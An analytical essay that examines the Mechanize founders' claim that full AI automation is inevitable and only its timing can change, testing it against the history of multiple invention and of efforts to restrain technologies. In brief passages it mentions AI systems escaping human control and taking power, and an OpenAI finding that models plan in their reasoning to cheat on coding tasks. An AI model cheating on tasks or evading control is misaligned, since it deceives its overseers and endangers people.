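# The Mechanize founders' argument that AI's course is fixed and only its timing can change

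## Who made the argument and what it claims

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely shapes society, leaving people little room to choose. In October 2025, three founders of the AI company Mechanize applied a version of this view to their own field. In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) argue that people will build AI able to do virtually every job regardless of what anyone decides now, that only the date is open, and that an earlier date is better. They call this end state full automation and contrast it with augmentation, the use of AI to make human workers more productive without replacing them, which they expect to be a passing stage.

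### The founders and their company

All three worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and forecasts its course. Besiroglu described how it began in a 2025 interview that he and Erdil gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu had been doing research at MIT, disliked the bureaucracy, and started Epoch with Jaime Sevilla shortly before ChatGPT appeared. He had met Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus, and found that Erdil knew more about economic growth than almost any of Besiroglu's fellow graduate students at Cambridge. Epoch hired Erdil. Barnett, who has a computer science degree from Berkeley, was also a researcher there.

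Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced their company, Mechanize, on April 17, 2025. Their launch statement gave the company's aim as "the full automation of the economy" and estimated the size of the market from total wages, around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They were betting that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary labor, and much less from AI systems acting as brilliant scientists.

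Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI laboratories. Its engineers build each environment to simulate a piece of work, starting with software engineering tasks such as finding a fault in a codebase or adding a feature. A laboratory's model attempts the task, and a grading system scores the result. The laboratory then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely and repeats the cycle. Mechanize does not train models itself. One of its tests, from May 2026, gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

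The same report dates the company's last known funding round to April 2026, when it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August, Google was negotiating to hire some of its staff and license its technology. Business Insider first reported the talks, citing four people familiar with them, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) followed the same day. The price under discussion was more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize had about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). The proposed license was non-exclusive, so Mechanize would keep its technology and could continue selling it to others.

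Google has since completed the deal, according to a September 12, 2026 Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu, Mechanize's former chief executive, lists himself on LinkedIn as working at Google DeepMind since August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly moved there too. Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize. Sina says the company has lost its founding team, but Besiroglu is the only founder it names, so it is unclear whether Erdil and Barnett also moved. The final price is also unclear.

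The founders have had a financial stake in the future they describe. So have their investors, who include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and Patel, who disclosed his stake alongside the interview. The essay ends with an appeal for software engineers to apply. These interests are a reason to look harder at the steps where a reader has little to go on except the founders' judgment, though they do not make a premise false.

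### When they expected it

The founders think the outcome is certain, but the dates they gave in 2025 were surprisingly distant, and they disagreed with each other. Patel introduced his guests, Erdil and Besiroglu, as having timelines of 2045 or later. That fits Erdil, who gave about 2045 for AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu said to take five years, or 20%, off Erdil's figure, which puts him at roughly 2040.

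In an Epoch podcast from about the same time, Erdil and Barnett compared forecasts, with Erdil at the slow end of the institute's range of views and Barnett at the fast end. Barnett's median forecast for AI capable of driving economic growth of 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years, was 10 to 15 years away or even less. He put the growth itself about 20 years away, because he was only 70 or 80% sure that the capabilities would produce it. Erdil thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away. His forecast in November 2023 had been 40 years, but the new one was still a decade later than the date he gave Patel.

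Besiroglu explained the reasoning behind the longer dates to Patel. He said that over the previous decade AI had gained one big new ability roughly every three years, first games, then language, then abstract reasoning, while the computing power used in training grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. AI still lacked several abilities, including acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks. Yet training compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers and their supply chains would take up a sizable share of world output.

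Some of those missing abilities have arrived faster than this picture implied. In the spring of 2025, Erdil said that AI systems couldn't book a flight properly, though he expected that to change within the year. That May, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) that models only assisted engineers, who had to keep coding agents on "a very short leash". Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by 2026 models were completing software tasks that take a professional a full day.

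Other forecasters have revised their timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. None of Mechanize's founders appears to have published a revised date.

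### The five premises

The October essay opens with a choice the founders say they faced, between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, where people can put up barriers but the water will still reach the valley floor. It takes five premises to get from this comparison to their advice to hurry.

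1. Inventions follow a roughly fixed order once their prerequisites exist.
2. Societies can delay, but not forgo, a technology that gives quick and overwhelming advantages.
3. AI that replaces human labor is such a technology.
4. Full automation is very good on balance.
5. Its arriving sooner does not make the outcome worse.

The founders argue that technology develops in a fixed order set by a "tech tree", a branching structure in which each invention depends on earlier ones. They write that people discover this tree rather than design it. Their evidence is that separate inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time, and that civilizations with no contact developed similar technologies.

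The premise about delay is narrower than the essay's title suggests. The founders know that nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples. They set nuclear power aside because other fuels do much the same job, and cloning because any advantage from it would take decades or more to appear. Their claim therefore covers only technologies that have no close substitute and bring very large benefits quickly. They concede that "delaying or regulating" even these may still be possible. Their own advice depends on that concession, because if nobody could change when a technology arrives, trying to speed it up would be as pointless as trying to ban it.

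To show that AI belongs in this class, Barnett and colleagues assume that a machine could in principle perform any task. AI would then raise productivity almost everywhere, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They also have to show that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, and they use the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the supply of people limits the supply of clean rooms. A factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The example shows why replacement would scale better once a robot works well and costs less than a cleaner. It doesn't show how quickly that advantage would arrive, which matters because the premise about delay applies only to advantages that arrive quickly.

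Not every country would have to take part. Erdil told Patel that some societies may hold AI back through law or custom and grow more slowly, and agreed that one willing jurisdiction would be enough. Patel asked what would happen if the United States embargoed that jurisdiction. Besiroglu said an embargo was plausible once AI's power had become obvious, but that other countries would then also be tempted to copy the one that was growing.

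The essay lists the benefits as material abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Erdil told Patel that he expects wages to rise at first, because a worker whose job AI has partly automated earns more for the part that is left, and to fall eventually as AI competes for all work. He thinks that by then people will own enormous amounts of capital, and that even those who own none will be much better off than today. He did not explain in that answer how people without capital would benefit, though under full automation they would have neither wages nor assets to live on.

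The founders never state the fifth premise in the essay, but their advice to hurry does not follow without it. Full automation could be certain to come and good on average, yet still be less likely to go well if it were rushed. The founders also do not discuss catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems escape human control and kill people on a vast scale or permanently take power from them. Much of the worry concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, which may take time.

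Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu why speed matters so much if it makes success less likely. Besiroglu replied that it was unclear whether any such trade-off exists. Erdil argued that alignment research depends on having large models to study. He said researchers limited to the computing budgets of 2016 would have found none of what has since proved useful, and a pause today would waste the coming decade in the same way. He also doubted that anyone can predictably steer the distant future. Besiroglu expects the transition to spread across many organizations under economic pressure, so that no single laboratory's decisions matter much. When Patel asked whether speed helps with safety or merely does no harm, Erdil chose the second. On that view, the deaths that would occur during a year of delay are reason enough not to delay.

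This position is more cautious than the essay's tone suggests. Not knowing whether haste raises or lowers the risk is different from knowing that it has no effect, and Patel observed that if the whole future were at stake, even a small change in the odds would outweigh a year's benefits. Erdil accepted that people have more leverage over the future now than in earlier periods, but thought it was still low in absolute terms. His example from 2016 counts against freezing computing power for years, but much less against a slower build-up in which models keep improving and researchers get more time with each generation.

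The two founders also doubted the danger itself. Erdil asked Patel to look at existing AI systems and say whether he could imagine them seizing power. Patel cited an OpenAI finding in reply, that models sometimes plan in their written reasoning to cheat on coding tasks. Besiroglu argued that conflicting values alone do not usually start wars, because both sides do better by settling. Patel replied that people who knew they were outmatched might settle for very little and lose control of the future without a fight.

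### Same destination, same order, same manner

Barnett and colleagues' most sweeping statement is that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and roughly the same way, whatever it chooses now. It contains three claims of increasing strength, and evidence for one may lend little support to the next.

The weakest claim is that full automation will come eventually. It could be true even if automation were delayed by a century and people had a great deal of choice along the way.

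The claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order is stronger, and it would rule out differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. The tech tree alone does not establish a fixed order, because it only requires some technologies to precede others. In the essay's examples, lens grinding must come before the telescope and electricity generation before the electric light, which leaves six possible orders for the four inventions. If a protective technology and a dangerous one are on separate branches, something other than the tree must determine which comes first. The founders propose economic incentive, which laws and public spending can change.

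The claim about manner is the strongest, and would cover what values AI systems have, who controls them and what safeguards surround them. Erdil conceded a good deal to Patel on this claim. He called languages, religions and to some extent fashion path-dependent, meaning that an early event or choice can lastingly affect how they turn out. But he credited the end of slavery more to deep economic forces than to abolitionists. He found it plausible that aligning today's AI with bad values could affect the future, though he doubted that people can now influence much of what they care about. He recommended training present systems to value happiness and dislike suffering, and building up the capacity to intervene later if something goes wrong.

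That advice makes sense only if how AI arrives is still partly undecided. Even so, the prediction of full automation can still be right, because it depends only on the claim about where AI ends up. The case for hurrying is easier to challenge, because if people can influence how AI arrives, the time they have to do so has some value.

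## What the history of invention shows

The founders base their case for a fixed order of invention on multiple discovery, in which people or groups independently discover or invent the same thing, and on similarities between societies that had no contact.

### Inventors who arrived together

Barnett and colleagues begin with aluminum. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make it by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, the method smelters still use. In the spring of 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. The telephone is the weakest of these examples, because people still dispute whether Bell and Gray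 worked independently. One Bell biographer, cited in Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, thinks Gray had the idea only after hearing rumors about Bell's plans.

The founders' most recent example is OpenAI's GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model of that level first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The two-year gap is short, but the founders picked an invention that had succeeded and measured from when its last prerequisite arrived. A fair test would also count inventions whose prerequisites existed for decades before anyone combined them.

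The gap also doesn't show how long the world would have waited without OpenAI. *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the founders by Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, credits recent progress to several decisions that were not obviously good business. Google published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there doubted it would succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. His estimate is a guess, but even a difference of a few years would matter in an argument about whether to hurry.

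In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton traces the main elements of the idea of multiple discovery to Francis Bacon and observes that scholars have kept rediscovering it. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases in 1922, and Merton later assembled more than 260.

The founders quote Merton's 1961 paper, where he calls multiples the dominant pattern and says that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. They leave out his next sentence, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, in which he hypothesizes that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person appears to have made. Merton was proposing what would have happened if the first discoverer had failed, but the founders present his words as evidence of how often multiples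 occur.

Merton also argued in the 1963 paper that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The founders write as if the knowledge and tools were sufficient, but a tech tree doesn't determine which problems people work on. They could answer that profit attracts enough investigators, as it plainly does in AI.

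### How often it happens

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) comes closer than a list of famous coincidences to showing how often different people arrive at the same invention. Potter checked each of the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's list of historic inventions. For 105, he found that someone else had described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72, someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

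This is good evidence for the founders' argument, and legal scholarship supports it too. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys which found that two or more teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Potter warns that it is hard to establish whether inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for instance, began work on vulcanized rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The evidence is also limited because any list of historic inventions, however carefully compiled, leaves out technologies that nobody invented.

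The rates are far lower for ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumes the average project was half finished, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, two or more teams independently solved the same structure for 2.9% of the proteins. US patent records give a rate of only about 0.02%, based on 1,329 disputes over who invented first, compared with 6.3 million patents.

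Clancy then asks what would happen to an idea that its discoverer dropped. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it in any given year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas attract more people, and if their annual chance of publication were 10%, the chance of remaining unpublished would fall to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology are robust to losing a discoverer, but the smaller offshoots are not. The ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

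At the other extreme, many companies and governments can see the importance of full automation and are spending heavily on AI, so on this evidence it would still happen if one laboratory withdrew.

### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that a simple model of chance could account for multiples. Suppose 1,000 searchers each independently pick one of 1,000 possible discoveries at random. Each searcher misses a given discovery with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.368. The other figures follow from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, independent events.

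| Searchers who make the discovery | Discoveries, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

The last three rows add up to 264 multiples, although no discovery in the model was inevitable. If one searcher doesn't take part, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the other 999 will find what that searcher would have found. Individuals are therefore often replaceable, even though the group misses more than a third of what it could have found.

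The model is an even bigger problem for the claim that inventions come in a fixed order. Every discovery in it is available from the start, and if the searchers work over many years, each is equally likely to come first. The model still produces many multiples, so a historian who found hundreds of them could not tell from their number whether the inventions had arrived in a fixed or random order.

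In 1978 the psychologist Dean Simonton tested Price's model on the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that the model accounted for almost all the variation in how many people independently made each discovery. He inferred that many possible discoveries had never been made, and that technical and scientific advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". A year later he compared three explanations, using 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

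The founders could fairly object that people don't search only once. If 1,000 new people search in each generation, and the discoveries stay equally easy to find, the share still undiscovered falls to about 14% after two generations and below 1% after five. Repeated searching makes nearly every discovery happen eventually, but it doesn't determine the order in which they happen.

Newer data also fit the model less well. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. Some of these groups were much larger than a Poisson distribution predicts, and Merton's and Simonton's lists had the same long tail. A natural explanation is that researchers crowd around some problems and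 neglect others, which agrees with Clancy's finding about important ideas.

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding and institutions shape how and when they occur. But their measure is loose. They count Alan Turing's imaginary machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus as one discovery, although these are two very different ways of defining computation. They also present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, though Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data.

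### One scientific culture, or several

Hall and Héroult lived an ocean apart, but they had learned the same chemistry, and the dynamo had recently made electricity cheap enough for both of them. Merton himself argued that scientists who are "remote in space" respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and he dismissed the isolated scientist, the Robinson Crusoe of science, as a figment. Multiple discovery within a connected culture shows that a discovery usually didn't depend on any one person there, but it can't show what a separate culture would have done.

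Cases where scientific communities were partly cut off from each other give some idea of how far research can diverge. Clancy describes how the First World War split science in two. The share of scientists' citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and the topics on the two sides drifted further apart with each year of fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up fields that Americans had barely entered. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stumped by a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might help, before learning that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. These communities had started from the same textbooks and still diverged, but mostly in their choice of topics, so the fundamentals may have been much the same on both sides.

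Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs and the Spanish to show how civilizations develop without shared knowledge. The two had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, both had irrigated and terraced farmland, street grids around central plazas, a concept of zero, dyed cotton cloth, currency and monumental stone buildings. Both also had monarchs, hereditary nobles and tax officials. They add that distant civilizations separately developed metallurgy, the wheel, writing and the bureaucratic state, and conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

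This evidence avoids the problem of a shared scientific culture, but there isn't much of it. The Spanish got their zero from India by way of Arabic mathematicians, and much else on the list from other peoples of the Old World. The comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, so a long list of similarities doesn't amount to many independent trials. The founders also chose which features to compare, and others would have shown differences, such as the Aztecs' lack of iron tools, guns and ocean-going ships.

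Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen made small wheeled figures, which Drago calls children's toys (archaeologists have also suggested ritual uses), but there is no sign that anyone there built a cart, even though the Maya had raised causeways, one more than 60 miles long. Historians often say Mesoamericans had no carts because they lacked suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

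A llama that can pull a cart might be more useful as a pack animal on a mountain road with steps, so the usual explanation may well be right. But it doesn't help the founders much, because if a wheel was hardly worth having without oxen or horses, its place in the sequence depended on which animals happened to live nearby.

The founders' parallel from biology has a similar weakness. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, separately evolved camera-like eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that evolution has produced many other ways to compete, and that spiders have eight eyes. Insects see well enough to fly with compound eyes, which are built quite differently. Even the camera-like eyes, which serve the same function, are still wired differently. In vertebrates, the nerve fibers run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which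 creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because the fibers run behind the retina.

### Inventions that people lost or did not use

Drago also points to technologies that disappeared. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon, by about the first century BC. Machines of similar complexity did not appear again until the fourteenth century AD at the earliest. Roman builders made a very durable concrete, and later builders lost the recipe. Drago overstates its quality by calling it the most resilient concrete ever made. Modern concrete is generally stronger, and Roman structures have lasted partly because they contain no steel bars to rust.

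These cases show that knowledge can vanish for a very long time. They are weaker evidence against a fixed order, because later engineers did build complex gearing and good concrete. Drago anticipates this answer and calls it unfalsifiable, since supporters of the thesis can always say that a missing invention needed more time. Mexico has wheels today, but the Spanish brought them, and Drago is right that spreading an invention is different from inventing it again.

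The objection works against any version of the thesis that has no time limit. Drago finds the same fault in the founders' exception for technologies without a decisive advantage, since they can always say afterwards that any technology a society failed to develop was not decisive. The founders could fix both problems by saying beforehand which technologies qualify and how soon they should appear, but they do not do so in the essay.

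### Designs that stuck

The same invention can have different effects in different societies. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in China around 1040, four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg's press. Chinese printers needed thousands of different characters, and for most books they went on carving whole pages into wood. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and movable type spread across the continent within decades. China already had a thriving woodblock book trade, so access to books differed less than printing technique did. Erdil had conceded to Patel that languages are path-dependent, and scripts seem to be too. That would weaken any reply from the founders that a writing system is just one more constraint on what works.

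The best-known dispute about path dependence in design concerns the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY had won because of an early lead. Typists learned it because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that those experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They pointed to a more careful government test from 1956, which found no advantage in retraining.

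Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case that the market did not choose a much worse keyboard. But history could still determine which of several similarly good layouts people adopt. This matters for AI because two equally profitable designs could differ in how easily people can understand or correct them, and competition alone would give no reason to expect the easier one.

### How far a first approximation reaches

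The founders' best reply is that they claimed only "a first approximation", so details such as the loss of concrete and odd keyboard layouts don't disprove the broad pattern. The pattern is real over thousands of years. For example, farming came before cities and states in both hemispheres.

Decisions about AI depend on much shorter intervals, and the founders' example shows how much these can matter. In 1519 the Aztecs and the Spanish were, on the founders' account, moving along the same path, but the Spanish were ahead in steel, guns and ships. With those advantages, and helped by smallpox and local allies, the Spanish destroyed the Aztec state in about two years.

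The history of invention best supports the weakest of the founders' three claims, that a technology many capable people want and can foresee will probably arrive as long as they are free to keep looking for it. The claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order is harder to defend, because people can shift their attention from one branch of technology to another. The history gives least support to the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same way whatever people choose.

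## What attempts to stop or steer technologies show

The founders' second premise is that societies can delay but not forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. Supporting it requires cases in which people tried to stop a technology, which nobody tried very hard to do with the telephone or the jet engine. The founders offer several such cases and explain the results with the rule they also apply to nuclear power, that restraint works where a close substitute exists and fails where a technology does what nothing else can. Their main example of failure is nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any conventional alternative.

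### The founders' cases

The table covers their cases and one they leave out, biological weapons.

| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | What governments restricted | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1500s | Cheap books, at once | Hand copying, far slower | Mostly content | Little in Western Europe | Presses spread, and so did Protestantism in much of Europe |
| British textile machinery, 1700s to 1843 | Much cheaper yarn and cloth, within years | Hand spinning and weaving | Exports, and emigration of skilled workers | About 20 years for American cotton spinning | Emigrants and smugglers carried the designs abroad |
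| Strong encryption, 1990s | Secure messages and payments, at once | Weaker encryption | Exports from the United States | Up to nine years for some products | The US government dropped most controls in 2000 |
| Human cloning | Uncertain, after decades | Ordinary reproduction | Cloning to produce a child | About 30 years so far | No confirmed birth |
| Nuclear power | Cleaner air and steady power, over decades | Coal, gas, hydropower | Construction and operation | Decades in some countries | France built many plants, Italy banned them |
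| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming, at once | An ally's nuclear protection | Spread to new countries | Open-ended for most countries that considered them | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Development and possession | Unclear | Most states seem to comply, but the Soviet Union cheated |

The printing example is mainly about ideas. Catholic rulers used presses to print approved books. Francis I of France did try to stop printing altogether. He banned it in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but backed down within weeks, which is good evidence for the founders' argument. But in Spain and Italy, censorship worked better than they suggest. Inquisitors policed books and readers, and Protestantism never took hold. In the Ottoman Empire, the first press for books in Turkish opened only in the 1720s, more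 than 250 years after Gutenberg's. Historians disagree about how much of that gap was due to a ban and how much to weak demand.

Britain's restrictions on exporting machinery began in the eighteenth century, earlier than the founders say, and lasted until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, emigrated in 1789 and had Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent. The British government was trying to keep the machines in Britain, where manufacturers used as many as they could. Its failure shows how hard it is to keep a technology from rivals, which is a different problem from agreeing with them to do without it.

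The founders write that the United States prosecuted encryption developers and promoted mandatory backdoors. But investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years and never charged him, and the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read encrypted calls, was officially voluntary. The chip failed within about three years, but export controls on strong encryption lasted until 2000. Under those controls, companies shipped deliberately weakened encryption abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it. The controls did not stop strong encryption, but they were still making it less safe to use 15 years after they ended.

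Human cloning is the exception to the founders' argument. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. The founders answer that the benefits would come too slowly, which is reasonable, since even a brilliant person's clone would take years to grow up. But this removes a counterexample without adding evidence for their argument. The two clearest failed attempts to stop a technology left on their list, those against machinery and encryption, were each made by one government acting alone.

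### Weapons that most countries went without

Nuclear weapons should be the founders' best case, because they give such a large and immediate advantage. Yet they have spread much more slowly than many people feared. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he feared that, unless efforts at control succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1975, or seven counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and there are nine today.

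Most of the countries that explored building nuclear weapons stopped before acquiring them. According to Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, 31 countries at least explored a weapons program, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, built six bombs and then scrapped them in 1990–91. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, points out that it is the only country to have dismantled an arsenal it had built itself.

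The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 cannot fully explain why countries held back from building nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes it as weak in its early years, with no effective verification, and several countries with active weapons programs refused to join. The founders could reply that many of the countries that held back had a substitute, because the United States had promised to defend them. That is plausible for West Germany, Japan and South Korea. But governments created that substitute through alliances, which changes what the founders' rule means. Most countries may be able to do without even a unique technology if others give them a reason to.

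The countries that already had large arsenals did cut them. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of more than 80%. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, and the number available for military use is rising again. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes the continuing fall in the total entirely to the dismantling of retired American and Russian warheads, and projects that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. The United States and Russia could still destroy each other after the cuts, so they gave up little of the advantage the founders have in mind.

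The record on biological weapons offers less hope for restraint. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and the episode shows that an unverified promise does little to restrain a country that suspects everyone else is cheating too.

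This evidence supports a narrower version of the founders' premise. Determined governments have kept a weapon as decisive as the nuclear bomb out of most countries' hands for 80 years, but they have not eliminated it.

### Technologies that people left alone

Failed bans are easier to remember than weapons that nobody built. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas makes this point in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), where he lists projects that governments abandoned, including radioactive "death dust" and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Historians may also overlook cases of restraint because they assume afterwards that the abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas has compiled a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, but many still need investigation.

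Some of the cases look weak. Maas argues that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because people preferred gasoline cars, which they saw as more masculine and better for touring, but early electric cars also had short ranges. A country with ordinary hydrogen bombs would gain little from Edward Teller's gigantic one, so the substitutes rule easily explains that case.

The research group AI Impacts has looked for harder cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of potential harms to others. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of them in detail, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

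Geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts also says safety rules made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build.

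These sums would tempt anyone who could collect them, but it is often unclear who could. A cooler planet benefits everyone, including countries that paid nothing, and Pfizer would not necessarily have earned much more by finishing a vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. It also expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas finds that past restraint was easier when a project had a long, uncertain path with no profitable uses along the way, which does not describe AI. In both respects, AI is closer to the kind of technology the founders have in mind than most technologies people have given up.

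The longer list in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes human genetic engineering, nanotechnology and nuclear explosions for construction, but the group has not investigated these cases. So there is still no good estimate of how often people do not pursue a valuable technology.

### How to test the rule

Drago objects that the founders can decide afterwards which advantages were decisive, and his objection applies to these cases too. Nuclear weapons and cloning differ in obvious ways, so the distinction has some basis, but the founders never say how large an advantage must be, or how quickly it must appear, to count as decisive.

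They could fix this with numbers. The rule might cover any technology that informed people expect to raise an adopter's output or military strength by at least 10% within ten years, with no substitute at less than twice the cost. They might then predict that some country will deploy it within 30 years of its becoming feasible. Researchers could test the rule on proposals in 1950s government and engineering archives, using only what people believed at the time, and count how many went ahead. They would need to include successes as well as abandoned projects, which neither Maas's list nor the one from AI Impacts is meant to do.

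The prediction should also distinguish adoption by every country from adoption somewhere in the world. Japan's decision not to build nuclear weapons would count against the claim that every country must adopt a decisive technology, but not against the claim that someone will.

### Making a substitute

The founders treat the existence of a substitute as a given, but Drago's best counterexample, renewable energy, shows that people can create one. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price, but governments subsidized wind and solar power anyway. As manufacturers made more solar panels, they learned to make them cheaply, and solar power now often costs less than coal. Drago says that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but that figure is closer to their share of generating capacity, and they actually produce about a third.

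According to AI Impacts, the cost of nuclear power was falling as builders gained experience, until regulation and public opposition from about 1970 reduced the number of new plants and left builders fewer chances to learn. Coal and gas therefore looked like better substitutes for nuclear power partly because governments had held it back. The founders' rule can still describe which technologies are easy to restrict today, but past policy helped determine which ones those are.

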